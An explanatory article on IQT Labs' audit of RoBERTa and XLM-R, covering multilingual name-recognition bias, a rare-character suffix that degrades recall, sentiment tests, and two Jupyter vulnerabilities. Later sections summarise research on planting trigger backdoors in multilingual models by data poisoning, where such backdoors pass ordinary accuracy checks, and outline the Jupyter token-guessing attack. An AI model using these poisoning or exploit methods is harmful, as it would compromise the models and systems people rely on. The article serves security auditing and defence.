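# IQT Labs' audit of the RoBERTa language model

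## What IQT Labs audited and how

In 2022 IQT Labs, a research group that serves the US national security community, audited RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019 for anyone to download. An audit here is a structured examination of an AI model or tool for risks. The auditors tested whether the model recognises people's names equally well in different languages and found no large gap for most languages. They also found that adding a rare group of characters to a name made the model perform worse, and that the model tended to link rare names with negative statements. During the audit they discovered two security flaws, since patched, in Jupyter, software that data scientists commonly use to run such models.

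IQT Labs (2022) announced these findings that December along with a full report, *AI Assurance Audit of RoBERTa, an Open Source, Pretrained Large Language Model*. Its staff also described the work in blog posts and two conference papers. This account relies on those, so its description of how the audit ran comes largely from the auditors themselves.

The Labs' parent, In-Q-Tel (IQT), is a not-for-profit investor that grew out of the CIA and has served the national security agencies since 1999, mostly by funding young technology companies. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, describe the Labs as a subsidiary that openly explores "proxy problems of national interest". A proxy problem is a public stand-in for work that an agency would do in secret, which explains why an organisation with such clients would test a free model and publish the results. Axios'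 *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) reports that In-Q-Tel turned to fewer and larger investments in May 2026, and that about a dozen people lost their jobs or left as a result. In-Q-Tel is still active, but it is unclear whether the Labs still operate as a separate unit.

### A model that fills in blanks

RoBERTa is a reworked version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. RoBERTa fills in a missing word in an existing sentence. Neither model is a chatbot like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only weeks before the audit report came out and which writes a reply piece by piece.

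That skill comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. According to *roberta-base*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, the training procedure hides 15% of the words in a passage at random, and the model has to predict them from the rest. Nobody needs to label the text, so developers can use enormous amounts of it. Filling gaps is seldom useful in itself, but a model that does it well has learned a lot about how words are used in context. Developers build on this by fine-tuning the pretrained model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one particular job.

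The most important task in the audit was named entity recognition (NER), which means finding the people, places, organisations and other named things in a text. Chadda and colleagues give the example "2012's AlexNet is named for Alex Krizhevsky." A working NER system marks "2012's" as a date, "AlexNet" as a product and "Alex Krizhevsky" as a person.

Models like RoBERTa break text into subwords, groups of characters that each count as one unit. "Robertson", for example, might be split into "Robert" and "son". This lets a model with a limited set of subwords handle words that never appeared in its training text. But an unfamiliar name may be split into very rare subwords, which the model has had little chance to learn about.

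"RoBERTa" in the audit's title refers to more than one model. The original, released in 2019, was trained on English text. For the name-recognition test, the auditors used XLM-R, a multilingual version from the same year, which Facebook's researchers pretrained on about 2.5 terabytes of text in roughly 100 languages. Calix and Ben-Joseph note in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models* that English and Russian were well represented and Korean much less so. For a second test, in which the model filled in blanks, the auditors used a model similar to the English original. A result from one test may not hold for the model used in the other.

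The auditors examined four variants, the "base" and "large" sizes of RoBERTa and XLM-R. Chadda and colleagues counted about 27.2 million downloads of the four from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between 15 July and 15 August 2023. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but the figure shows that a four-year-old model still circulated widely. Calix and Ben-Joseph point out that running one of these models takes three to five lines of code, and that many of the developers who write those lines treat the model as a black box.

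### Why the Labs began auditing

IQT Labs set up its auditing programme in the spring of 2021. The immediate reason was that the US intelligence agencies' guide for staff who buy, build or use AI contained no test procedures or pass marks. The agencies had published this guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, in 2020. It consists mainly of questions under ten headings, which run from purpose and legal obligations to testing, documentation and periodic review. Staff should consider, for example, how complete their data are, how much bias they are willing to accept, and what level of precision or recall they require. (Recall is the share of relevant items that a system finds.)

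In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Andrea Brennen, the Labs' deputy director, criticizes the section on bias for leaving open how to test a model and when an auditor should treat a bias as a significant risk. Chadda and colleagues go further and warn that guidelines of this type encourage superficial box-checking.

The guide's drafters had some reason to avoid specifics. They state that it "is not a checklist", and they had in mind uses ranging from routine business tasks to highly sensitive intelligence analysis, for which a single tolerable error rate would make little sense. They also did not regard every bias as a fault, since agencies deliberately select for foreign targets and limit their use of information about Americans. They wanted staff to reduce "undesired bias", the kind that could undermine analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. This is reasonable, but it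 doesn't tell an engineer which tests to run on a model.

(The framework has since changed its name. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports, and the intelligence community's website now lists a *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework*.)

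Past accidents gave the Labs another reason to start auditing. With BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that specialises in AI liability, they collected 169 failures of AI tools reported in the news from 1988 to 2021. In *AI Assurance*, a series of posts, Brennen and Ashley classed 95% of these as unintentional, caused by developers skipping tests, or by users misreading a result or trusting a tool beyond its limits. They acknowledge that the press covers only a fraction of failures. It probably misses successful covert attacks more often than public blunders, so the true share of deliberate harm may be higher. Still, the collection suggested that auditors should spend at least as much time on ordinary carelessness as on deliberate attacks.

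The Labs practised on one of their own tools, FakeFinder, a prototype that colleagues had built to detect deepfake videos. Brennen, a specialist in human-centred design, and Ryan Ashley, a software engineer with a background in security, audited it between July and September 2021. They concluded that the fakes in the main training data were all "face swaps", in which one person's face replaces another's. Users had no warning in the documentation or interface that the tool might miss other kinds of fake. BNH.AI ran bias tests on two of FakeFinder's six underlying models and found that one wrongly flagged East Asian faces as fake at more than six times the rate for White faces. Brennen and Ashley caution in a later post that the labels recorded perceived race and covered only a small subset of the videos. The exact multiple deserves little weight, but the gap was large enough to justify recommending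 a fix before anyone used the tool for real work.

### How the team examined RoBERTa

RoBERTa was a harder subject, and the team grew from two people to six. Fischer, the science writer whom the Labs invited to write *Interrogating RoBERTa*, says the newcomers were two data scientists, a software engineer who had worked on quality assurance for large systems, and a data visualisation expert with experience in code security. Brennen wanted a mix of professions to guard against a danger she calls "Model Groupthink". She argues that data scientists often think well of AI models, and that people with similar training may come to value agreement over an awkward finding.

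Brennen deliberately kept the team small, at six people. She told Fischer that the Labs could spend an infinite amount of time on an audit, but that a practical one has to fit a limited schedule and staff. The RoBERTa audit took several months. As in the FakeFinder audit, the team asked whether the tool's output is what its users think it is, and how anyone would find out.

BNH.AI again gave legal advice. Its founders, Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall, had just co-written *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with Greene, Perine and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. Burt complained that data scientists commonly look up the "best metrics" for fairness, apply them, and call the lawyers when it is already a mess. For RoBERTa, BNH.AI was involved earlier and helped the team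 define general categories of bias and draw up a high-level testing plan. For its name tests, the team used the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which flags a group whose rate falls below 80% of the comparison group's. BNH.AI had already supplied this rule for FakeFinder. Burt has praised the Labs for their openness to criticism, though the Labs were also a client of his firm.

According to Brennen, the auditors started by assuming that the tool was full of risks and vulnerabilities, and that any AI tool could cause harm in the real world. These assumptions were meant to motivate them, since people who expect to find a problem will look harder for one. But a team that expects a problem may also keep testing until a test appears to show one, so readers of its findings need to know how many earlier tests found nothing.

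They then looked at the model from four perspectives: ethics, bias, security and user experience. With FakeFinder, it was clear what to examine from each. Security covered the software and its infrastructure, bias covered the detection models and their training data, user experience covered how the interface presented results, and ethics covered the tool's place in an analyst's work. RoBERTa is a component from which other people build tools, so it had no interface and no assigned place in anyone's work, and the auditors had to imagine the missing parts. *Interrogating RoBERTa*, a separate IQT Labs case study, recounts that for the security work Ashley picked Jupyter Notebook as a likely platform for someone using the model, partly because the Labs' own data scientists used it.

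For the rest of the audit, they imagined an intelligence analyst who wants a list of everyone mentioned in a pile of documents. This scenario let them consider the harm an error could do. Brennen treats risk as a function of how probable a failure is and how much damage it does, and testing the model alone can estimate only the probability. For the analyst, a missed name might only reduce trust in the tool, or it might make an intelligence assessment wrong. And if the model found common English names reliably but missed Russian or Arabic ones, the omissions would be concentrated in particular groups of people, and the analyst would have no easy way to notice.

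To think through who else might suffer, the team drew up an ethical matrix. This is a table with one row for each group that a system affects and one column for each kind of concern. The philosopher Hanna Gunn and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the version that the Labs adopted, which has three columns: autonomy, well-being and justice. O'Neil's consultancy also uses a variant in which the columns come from interviews with the people affected. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* illustrates it with a payments company whose software blocks transactions that look fraudulent. In simplified form:

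| | An honest payment is blocked | A fraudulent payment gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | Major problem: the account is frozen | Indifferent |
| Payments company | Moderate worry: lost business and complaints | Harmed |

The consultancy colours each cell red, yellow or green by the seriousness of the concern. In this small example, the two errors hurt different people, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

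The team's earlier matrix for FakeFinder shows how the exercise works. Brennen and Ashley began with six groups, among them the tool's developers, its future users and the people who appear in the videos. They interviewed the developers, filled in the cells and marked the worrying ones in yellow or red. Then they showed the table to outsiders, including a media ethicist and a disinformation specialist, and asked what was missing. The second version added rows for media consumers and video producers and concentrated on the two ways the tool could be wrong. The method depends heavily on who takes part, and it doesn't guarantee that the list of groups is complete.

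The auditors had no in-house RoBERTa developers to interview, so they used earlier failures of language models from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI systems, to help construct the matrix. One entry shows why finding names matters outside intelligence work. Facebook's automated moderation failed to flag propaganda for the armed group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. Chadda and colleagues suspect that the system did not recognise the group's name, although only someone with inside knowledge of Facebook's software could confirm this. They say the catalogue's main weakness is that people record the harms that are easiest to observe, which may not be the most important. For example, an analyst's tool that silently drops a name from a list would be unlikely to produce an entry.

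## Bias in how the model handles names

Two of the auditors, Calix and Ben-Joseph, tested whether the model misses foreign names more often than English ones. They measured recall, the share of names in a text that the model finds, and divided its recall on names from another language by its recall on English names. A ratio of 1 means the model finds both equally well. They counted a difference as bias only when recall was at least 20% above or below the English figure, a threshold borrowed from the four-fifths rule.

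This definition gives engineers a ratio they can compute, but it is narrow. Recall doesn't measure false positives, so a model that marked every word in a novel as a person's name would have perfect recall in every language and count as unbiased. The ratio also leaves out much of what people fear from language models, such as insulting stereotypes.

### Swapping the names in novels

The team took 13 classic novels in English, including *The Great Gatsby* and *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, with every mention of a character already marked. A program replaced these mentions at random with names from one language at a time, and a version of XLM-R fine-tuned for name recognition then searched the altered text. The rest of each novel stayed the same, so the names should account for any difference in recall between, say, the English and Chinese versions.

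Fischer gives the example of *Anne of Green Gables*, where Anne might become Анастасия, Ольга or Сергей. An English-language report would normally write "Sergei", and a Cyrillic word stands out much more in an English sentence. If the whole Russian run used Cyrillic, the result may not hold for Russian names in the spelling analysts would mostly see. The result is also weak evidence about documents written in Russian, because the text around the names was English.

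The auditors expected to find bias and at first found none. Recall varied slightly between languages, but it stayed within the threshold for names from widely spoken languages such as Russian and Arabic, and from smaller ones such as Finnish, Icelandic and Amis, which people speak on Taiwan's east coast. Ricardo Calix told Fischer that this caused some frustration in the team. The result was still useful because *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper by XLM-R's developers, had reported name-recognition scores on two standard test collections that cover only English, German, Dutch and Spanish.

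The auditors kept adding languages until they reached Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in northern Taiwan. XLM-R's training data contained no Saisiyat, and recall on Saisiyat names fell below the threshold. According to Fischer, the team tried more than a dozen languages, and only Saisiyat failed. The paper that Calix, Ben-Joseph and five colleagues presented at a cybersecurity workshop in December 2022 may report only part of the search, since *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (Manafi and Krishnaswamy, 2024) counts eight foreign languages in it.

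After finding the Saisiyat result, the auditors proposed a cause and tested it on names from other languages. This makes the result more credible than an odd score with no follow-up, which a search this long can produce by chance.

### What passes the four-fifths rule

Calix and Ben-Joseph describe the four-fifths rule as a common way for US courts to decide whether bias is present, but its official role is more limited. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which set out how federal agencies judge employers' hiring tests. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), the agencies generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when an employer's selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The employer may then still show that the test is relevant to the job. Smaller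 gaps can also count as adverse impact if they are significant both statistically and in practice.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces this law, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the law may apply to hiring software. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, most likely the ones that contain this rule. Employment law doesn't govern a model that looks for names in documents. IQT Labs borrowed only the rule's number, so using that number here needs its own justification.

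It does badly when the model is good. Suppose, to take an invented case, that recall is 0.90 for English names and 0.75 for names from another language. The ratio is 0.83, which passes. Yet the model misses 10% of the English names and 25% of the others, so the analyst loses the second group two and a half times as often. The rule compares successes, while the analyst suffers from failures, and the mismatch gets worse as the English score improves. These figures, also invented, show the worst result that would still pass:

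| Recall on English names | Lowest passing recall on other names | English names missed | Other names missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 10% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 1% | 21% |

In the last row, the model misses foreign names about 20 times as often as English ones, but an auditor using the rule would report no bias.

Calix and Ben-Joseph set the bar so high because, in their view, some studies announce bias based on small differences that lie within the model's margin of error. This is a fair complaint, since a new random draw of names would change the recall a little even within one language. But a statistical test can distinguish a real gap from noise, while a flat 20% allowance excuses both. Suppose that each version of the novels contained 2,000 names. If each name were an independent trial, chance would rarely shift the gap in the first invented case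 by more than about two percentage points, and the gap is 15. Mentions of the same name aren't really independent, so the true margin would be wider, but the auditors could measure it by repeating the swap several times.

Other researchers have not built their definition of bias around such an allowance. Lassen, Almasi and colleagues, in *Detecting intersectionality in NER models*, treat bias as a systematic difference in error. They found that all the current Danish name-recognition models did systematically worse on minority ethnic names. IQT's own staff later moved away from the pass mark too. When Chadda and colleagues built a reusable version of the test, they called the quantity "multilingual robustness" and conceded that any particular threshold of "good enough" is difficult to defend for most such tests. The audit's finding of no bias for most languages therefore means only that their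 recall stayed within 20% of the English figure. Smaller gaps could still exist, and some might matter to an analyst.

### Why Saisiyat names were hard to find

The auditors looked for an explanation in subwords, the pieces into which the model splits a name. Calix and Ben-Joseph noticed that the Saisiyat names contained odd character combinations such as ":|'", which they believed were very rare or missing in the model's vocabulary and so gave it little information. The Amis results fit this explanation. Like Saisiyat, Amis isn't among XLM-R's hundred training languages, yet its names passed, so absence from the training data can't be the whole cause.

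If the explanation is right, the odd characters should lower recall wherever they appear. The auditors attached ":|'" to the end of names from the other languages and ran the model again. Recall fell for every language, significantly for most. They called this a backdoor, which stretches the usual meaning of the word. To test for the opposite effect, they then attached "son", the ending of English surnames such as Anderson and Peterson, so that Sofía became Sofíason, and recall rose.

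These two experiments are the best part of the bias work because the auditors changed one thing and observed the effect, but it is less clear what they changed. Calix and Ben-Joseph call ":|'" a syllable, but it contains no letters. In the romanised spelling of Taiwan's indigenous languages, an apostrophe often stands for a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh", and a colon can mark a long vowel. The vertical bar looks more like a separator left over from a data file. If so, the drop may have come from a badly cleaned list of names, and it might be smaller or absent for Saisiyat names written without the bar.

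The scoring could also exaggerate the effect. Under strict scoring, a model gets credit for a name only if it marks the whole name. A model that marked only "Peter" in "Peter:|'" would get no credit, even though it had found the person. An auditor could check for this by counting partial matches. Removing the marks from the Saisiyat names would help separate the effect of the language from that of its punctuation, as would adding an equally rare string of ordinary letters to the English names. Neither Calix and Ben-Joseph's post nor Fischer's article mentions such comparisons.

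The explanation for "son" is similarly uncertain. Calix and Ben-Joseph attribute its effect to its frequency, while Fischer writes that the model seemed to pick out pieces that are especially "namey". A test could use the ending "ing", which is very common in English but rare in names. If the model found Sofíaing as easily as Sofíason, frequency would be the better explanation, and if it didn't, nameyness would.

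Independent research supports the broader suspicion that models rely too much on the form of a name and too little on its context. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, collected 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which a name suggests one type of entity but the nearby words indicate another. In "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", for example, Obama is a Japanese city. Models based on BERT scored about 92 out of 100 on a standard news benchmark but only about 75 on these sentences. They scored above 98 on a control set that used the same names in their easier sense, so Wikipedia's style wasn't the problem. Neither a larger model nor one with four times as much training data did better.

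Ghaddar and colleagues kept only sentences that had already fooled another program, so 75 isn't a typical score. Their models also almost always detected the names, and their mistakes were in classifying them. The study therefore explains why a model might call a person a place, more than why it would miss the person altogether. Ghaddar and colleagues also object to random name swaps like the one IQT Labs used, because in a sentence such as "James won the league" only the name reveals whether the winner is a person or a team. If the name were unfamiliar, even a careful human reader would have to guess.

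Manafi and Krishnaswamy tested XLM-R itself on text in 21 languages. They fine-tuned it on a language with plenty of data, such as French, and tested it on a related or neighbouring language with less, such as Breton. Its performance depended largely on how many names the two languages shared. On this task and a second one, it always did worse than a version fine-tuned directly on the language with less data, by up to about 30%. This test is closer than the one on English novels to an analyst's work with foreign-language documents, and its result is less reassuring. It also suggests that the fine-tuning data matter, so a gap in one fine-tuned copy of XLM-R may not appear in another.

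XLM-R is still a standard baseline for multilingual name recognition. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) found that it transferred fairly well between European languages but worse to Japanese and Korean. They also tested three general-purpose models from 2025. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 0.50, while human annotators agreed with each other at 0.74 on the same scale. The researchers chose these models partly for cost and did not tune the prompts, so newer systems may do considerably better.

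### Whether adding "son" reduces bias

Calix and Ben-Joseph describe adding "son" to names as de-biasing. They imagine a college whose software for ranking applicants includes a name-recognition step. They suggest that if the software handled foreign names poorly, the college could add "son" to the names it feeds in.

Higher recall for everyone does not necessarily mean less bias by the auditors' measure, though. Suppose that recall starts at 0.90 for English names and 0.70 for another language, and that "son" adds six points to both, raising them to 0.96 and 0.76. The ratio rises only from 0.78 to 0.79, which still fails, and the gap remains 20 points. The improvement for all applicants is worth having, but bias shrinks noticeably only if the lagging language gains more than English does, or if the college alters only foreign names. To do the latter, it would first have to sort applicants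 by the apparent origin of their names, which is awkward for a step meant to make admissions fairer.

Adding "son" to every name in a document is also difficult in practice, because a program must first locate the names, which is the task the model was meant to perform. An analyst with a pile of documents has no list of the names in them, whereas a college has each applicant's name from the application form. The experiment is more useful as a clue to how the model works than as a way of reducing its bias.

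Ghaddar and colleagues tried to change the model instead. They added noise to the names during training, which pushed the model to rely less on the names and more on the surrounding words. This raised scores on their difficult sentences by about 13 points without changing performance on the ordinary benchmark. They didn't test the method on names from different languages, but it doesn't require changing anybody's name.

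### Filling in the blank

The auditors then tested whether the odd characters would disrupt a different model on a different task. They had a model similar to the English RoBERTa fill in the missing word in "NAME is carefully holding a ...", using names from the same lists as before. It might produce "Nina is carefully holding a baby" or "JJ is carefully holding a chainsaw". Since the task has no correct answer, they used a second model to rate how positive or negative each completed sentence sounded, on a scale from −1 to 1.

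With ordinary names, the scores were negative for only a few languages, including Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic. When ":|'" was attached to the names, the scores turned negative for almost every language except Indonesian. In December 2022, IQT Labs listed RoBERTa's "proclivity to assign negative sentiment to rare names" among the audit's main concerns.

The experiment doesn't support that wording. RoBERTa only chose the object, while the second model scored the sentiment of the whole sentence, including the name. Calix and Ben-Joseph report that "Satan is carefully holding a baby" got a very negative score, while the same sentence about Nina did not. Only the name differs, so the difference in scores comes entirely from how the sentiment model scored "Satan". The low scores for Korean or Arabic names could also come from the sentiment model, even if RoBERTa chose the same objects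 for every name.

The added characters complicate the result further, because ":|" is also an emoticon for a glum face. A sentiment model trained on social media posts might give a sentence a lower score for containing it, whatever the person was holding. That would produce much the same pattern as if RoBERTa had predicted "chainsaw" more often for rare names. It is also hard to judge the size of the effect from the sign of the score alone, since a score that falls from 0.05 to −0.05 becomes negative but changes little.

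A simple control would separate RoBERTa's effect on the scores from the sentiment model's. The auditors could have RoBERTa fill in an object for each name, then replace the name with "Someone" before scoring the sentiment. Any remaining difference would come from the objects RoBERTa filled in. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to conclude only that the two models in sequence gave lower scores to some groups of names, and that the difference could come from either model.

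Calix and Ben-Joseph wonder whether a rare name could put a job applicant's résumé at the bottom of a ranking. They did not test any résumés, and this could happen only if an employer used software that ranks people by the tone of sentences containing their names. Such software could harm an applicant whichever of its two models was at fault, so anyone who builds it should test the models together as well as separately.

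## Backdoors, software flaws and the risks of downloaded models

The auditors called ":|'" a backdoor because attaching it to a name made XLM-R worse at finding that name. In computer security, the word usually means hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. Replacing the model with a clean copy would remove a planted backdoor, but probably not the weakness that IQT Labs found.

### What counts as a backdoor

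*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the vocabulary that NIST, the US measurement agency, uses for attacks on AI models. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, often so slightly that a person would still read it correctly. This doesn't change the model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. Poisoning is also the usual way to create a backdoor. The attacker adds training examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger and to work normally otherwise. An attacker who has the model file can also directly change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

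Mistakes in the software around a model are a separate problem with a separate remedy:

| | What is wrong | What an attacker needs | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness to adversarial inputs | The model picked up unreliable habits in ordinary training | A way to get text in front of the model | Clean the input or retrain the model |
| Planted backdoor | Someone tampered with the training data or the weights | Access to the data or the model file | Get a clean copy |
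| Software flaw | The code around the model contains a mistake | Access to the computer or the user's browser | Install the patch |

By these definitions, ":|'" is an adversarial input. Calix and Ben-Joseph think it works because the model has rarely seen such characters. That would not require an attacker, and none of the Labs' posts suggests that anyone planted the weakness. It becomes a means of attack only when someone deliberately adds the characters to a name. The low recall on ordinary Saisiyat names isn't an attack, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures, such as inaccuracy, that happen without an adversary.

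Two of the suffix's effects made it look like a backdoor, but both are common in adversarial inputs. It lowered recall on names from every language, much like the "universal" attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which one small change makes a model misclassify most of the images it is added to. It also seemed to affect a second model on a second task, although the sentiment scores in that test may have come from a third model. Calix and Ben-Joseph found the second effect notable because a backdoor into one model may not affect a similar one. But adversarial inputs often work on more than one model, since separately trained models tend to make similar mistakes. If the second result holds up, it is mild evidence against a planted backdoor.

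Trying other rare strings would provide better evidence. If only ":|'" did any damage, tampering would become a more serious possibility.

The Labs' own wording varied. Calix told Fischer that the suffix was "a kind of poisoning" and imagined an attacker adding rare characters to sensitive words in social media posts. That might hide the words from a model that reads the posts, but it would leave the model unchanged, so it isn't poisoning either. Chadda and colleagues later said that the audit had identified a "model attack surface component", a more accurate term than "backdoor" that means one of the places where an attacker could interfere.

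An attack as crude as adding three odd characters to a name could still work. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial tool for detecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the tool had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods rather than the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. They had cropped, masked and blurred images, which takes more skill than adding characters to a name.

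A developer could strip ":|'" out before the text reaches the model. An attacker could then switch to other rare characters, and a broader filter might damage real Saisiyat names. Another defence is to train the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and researchers have broken many of the other proposed defences.

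### Backdoors that someone planted

In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three open multilingual models, Aya, Llama and Gemma, while fine-tuning them to rate how toxic a sentence is. The training set contained 24,000 sentences in six languages. In one language at a time, they inserted a trigger word into 600 to 1,000 harmless sentences and relabelled them as toxic. They then measured how often the trigger produced the wrong label in each language.

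The trigger "Google" succeeded less than 1% of the time in each of the six languages on the clean version of Aya. After poisoning, it succeeded between 54% and 98% of the time in the poisoned language. The clearest contrast with the audit is that Beniwal and colleagues trained the model to respond to their trigger, while the Labs' suffix worked on a model with no reported tampering.

A planted trigger doesn't need to be rare to work. Across all languages, rare triggers succeeded 19% of the time and common ones 17%, averaged over the three models. An auditor who searches only for strange character combinations could therefore miss a backdoor that responds to an ordinary word like "free".

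Whether a backdoor carried over into other languages depended heavily on the model. In Aya, the trigger "Google" never worked more than about 3% of the time outside the poisoned language. In Gemma, poisoning the Spanish sentences made it work in 78% of Portuguese cases and 65% of English ones, but almost never in Hindi. The results were also erratic. With the trigger "cf" in 600 English sentences, the attack on Gemma succeeded more than 90% of the time in every language, but with 1,000 poisoned sentences it succeeded in 72% of English cases and almost never in other languages. More poisoned data should not weaken an attack this much, so the details of each training run probably matter a lot. The study shows that backdoors can cross languages, but its percentages don't reliably indicate how often this would happen.

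Someone who downloaded a poisoned model and ran an ordinary accuracy test might have little reason to suspect a backdoor. In Aya, 600 poisoned sentences with "cf" lowered accuracy on normal text by at most about four percentage points, and in English not at all. Using more poisoned sentences made the attack easier to notice, often lowering accuracy in the poisoned language by 10 points or more. Beniwal and colleagues also tried a tool that traces how information flows through a model, but it did not reveal the trigger's influence. They tried only one such tool, so other methods may do better.

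### How a failed attack led to the Jupyter flaws

The security part of the audit produced a more conventional finding. Ashley targeted Jupyter Notebook, a program for writing and running code in a web browser alongside notes. It has millions of users, and according to the Labs' case study of the discovery, there were reports at the time of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) aimed at them.

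Ashley planned to begin with a cross-site scripting bug in Jupyter that researchers had disclosed in 2021. The bug let an attacker run malicious code in the victim's browser as if it belonged to a trusted page. On 25 April 2022, he tried to reproduce the attack on a test machine to show what could happen to a developer with an outdated version of Jupyter. The attack only partly worked, because he could read sensitive files but couldn't change them.

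After some experimenting, he found that he could change whatever he liked if his requests included an authorisation token, a random password that Jupyter generates each time it starts. This was not a flaw, since tokens are meant to grant access, but he began to wonder how well Jupyter protected it.

Jupyter Notebook runs a small server on the user's computer, and the browser requests files from it. The server works from a particular folder. If that is the user's home folder, it usually contains hidden files, including settings and login keys. Jupyter left these files out of folder listings, but it would still send one to any logged-in user who requested it by name. One hidden file contained the token in plain text. Its name included the server's process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program, so an attacker could try one number after another until a request succeeded.

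Ashley wrote a program to do this guessing and combined it with the 2021 attack. Within about three days of his first attempt, he could impersonate a legitimate user from a remote machine.

The Labs already had a procedure for such discoveries. Ashley and a colleague, Charlie Lewis, had sketched it the year before, after finding a more serious flaw in another tool during a project on 5G networks. Staff first confirm the problem and, where it helps, build a demonstration. They then tell the software's developers and request a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They may also write a fix. They keep the flaw private for 60 to 90 days so that the developers can release a patch before attackers learn of it.

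Ashley spent a week confirming his result before he contacted Jupyter's developers. They agreed with him and found that a related program, Jupyter Server, had the same problem. He chose to write the fix himself, telling the Labs that an unsolved problem "makes my fingers itch". He read through the source code line by line and found that Jupyter checked whether a folder was hidden before listing it, but did not check individual files. His patch added checks for reading, changing and deleting files. The developers publicly disclosed the two flaws on 14 June, 50 days after the failed attack.

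Ashley later realised that he had been running the 2021 attack incorrectly. Run correctly, the attack would have overwritten the files without a token, so he would never have looked for one. He calls the discovery a fluke. It was useful, but it provides little evidence of how many flaws a planned search of the same software would find. Fischer also notes that the security work wasn't a comprehensive analysis.

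### How serious the flaws were

MITRE, a non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, lists the two flaws as *Forced Browsing in Jupyter Notebook* (2022) and *Known or guessable hidden files may be accessed in Jupyter Server* (2022). The severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Jupyter Notebook | Jupyter Server |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2022-29238 | CVE-2022-29241 |
| Fixed in version | 6.4.12 | 1.17.1 |
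| Severity | 4.3 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Does the victim have to do something? | No | Yes |
| Possible exposure of data | Low | High |
| Possible changes to data | None | High |
| Possible disruption of service | None | High |

The Labs' case study makes the flaw sound much more serious than the Notebook entry does, stressing that even a small fraction of millions of users is a lot of people. The entry describes the flaw as "of relatively low impact" because the attacker must already be logged in. Someone logged in to Jupyter can normally run any code they like on the machine, including code that opens the same hidden files.

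That argument doesn't hold for the Server entry, which concerns the token. Malicious code in a logged-in user's browser could fetch the token and send it to an outsider, who could then connect directly, read private data and overwrite critical files. This attack is harder to carry out, since it requires a compromised browser and a server started in the home folder, but the entry has a higher score because the attack could give the outsider control of the computer.

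By Ashley's account, however, an attacker who ran the 2021 attack correctly could already change files. The token would mainly give them a direct connection that keeps working after the victim closes the malicious page, until Jupyter restarts. The flaw mattered more to people who had fixed the 2021 bug but whose browsers were vulnerable in some other way.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed both entries in April 2025 and recorded no exploitation of either flaw. This is consistent with problems that were worth fixing but never became an emergency. Both flaws were in Jupyter, so people who used it for other work were as exposed as those who used it to run RoBERTa.

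The public databases differ on some details that affect users. The MITRE entry for Notebook mentions no known workaround, but the full advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-v7vq-3x77-87vg* (2022), gives an easy one, which is to start the program in a folder without hidden files. For Server, CVEFeed's *Jupyter Server Access Token Leak* (2022) shows that NIST's analysts added their own assessment ten days after publication. They assumed that the attack was easy and required no action by the victim, which raised the score to 8.8. The lower score fits the published description better, since the attack depends on the victim's browser. NIST also listed only versions before 1.17.0 as vulnerable, but the fix arrived in 1.17.1, so a scanner using NIST's list would wrongly pass version 1.17.0.

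Published patches also do not reach every computer. As of a July 2025 update, OSV's *CVE-2022-29241* (2022) still listed no fixed version for Debian 11, an older release of a widely used Linux operating system.

### What else can go wrong with a downloaded model

Jupyter is a dependency, outside software that a system needs in order to run. The Labs' posts describe an attack on this one dependency and tests of how the models handle names. They don't describe checking whether the model files were safe to open, whether anyone had altered the weights, or whether the files came from the developer whose name they carried.

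Just opening a model file can be dangerous. For years, developers saved most models in a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. A malicious file could take over a machine before the model runs. Auditors are exposed to this risk because a bias test begins by loading the model. Since January 2025, PyTorch, the library that runs many of these models, has blocked such files from running arbitrary code by default, though users can override this.

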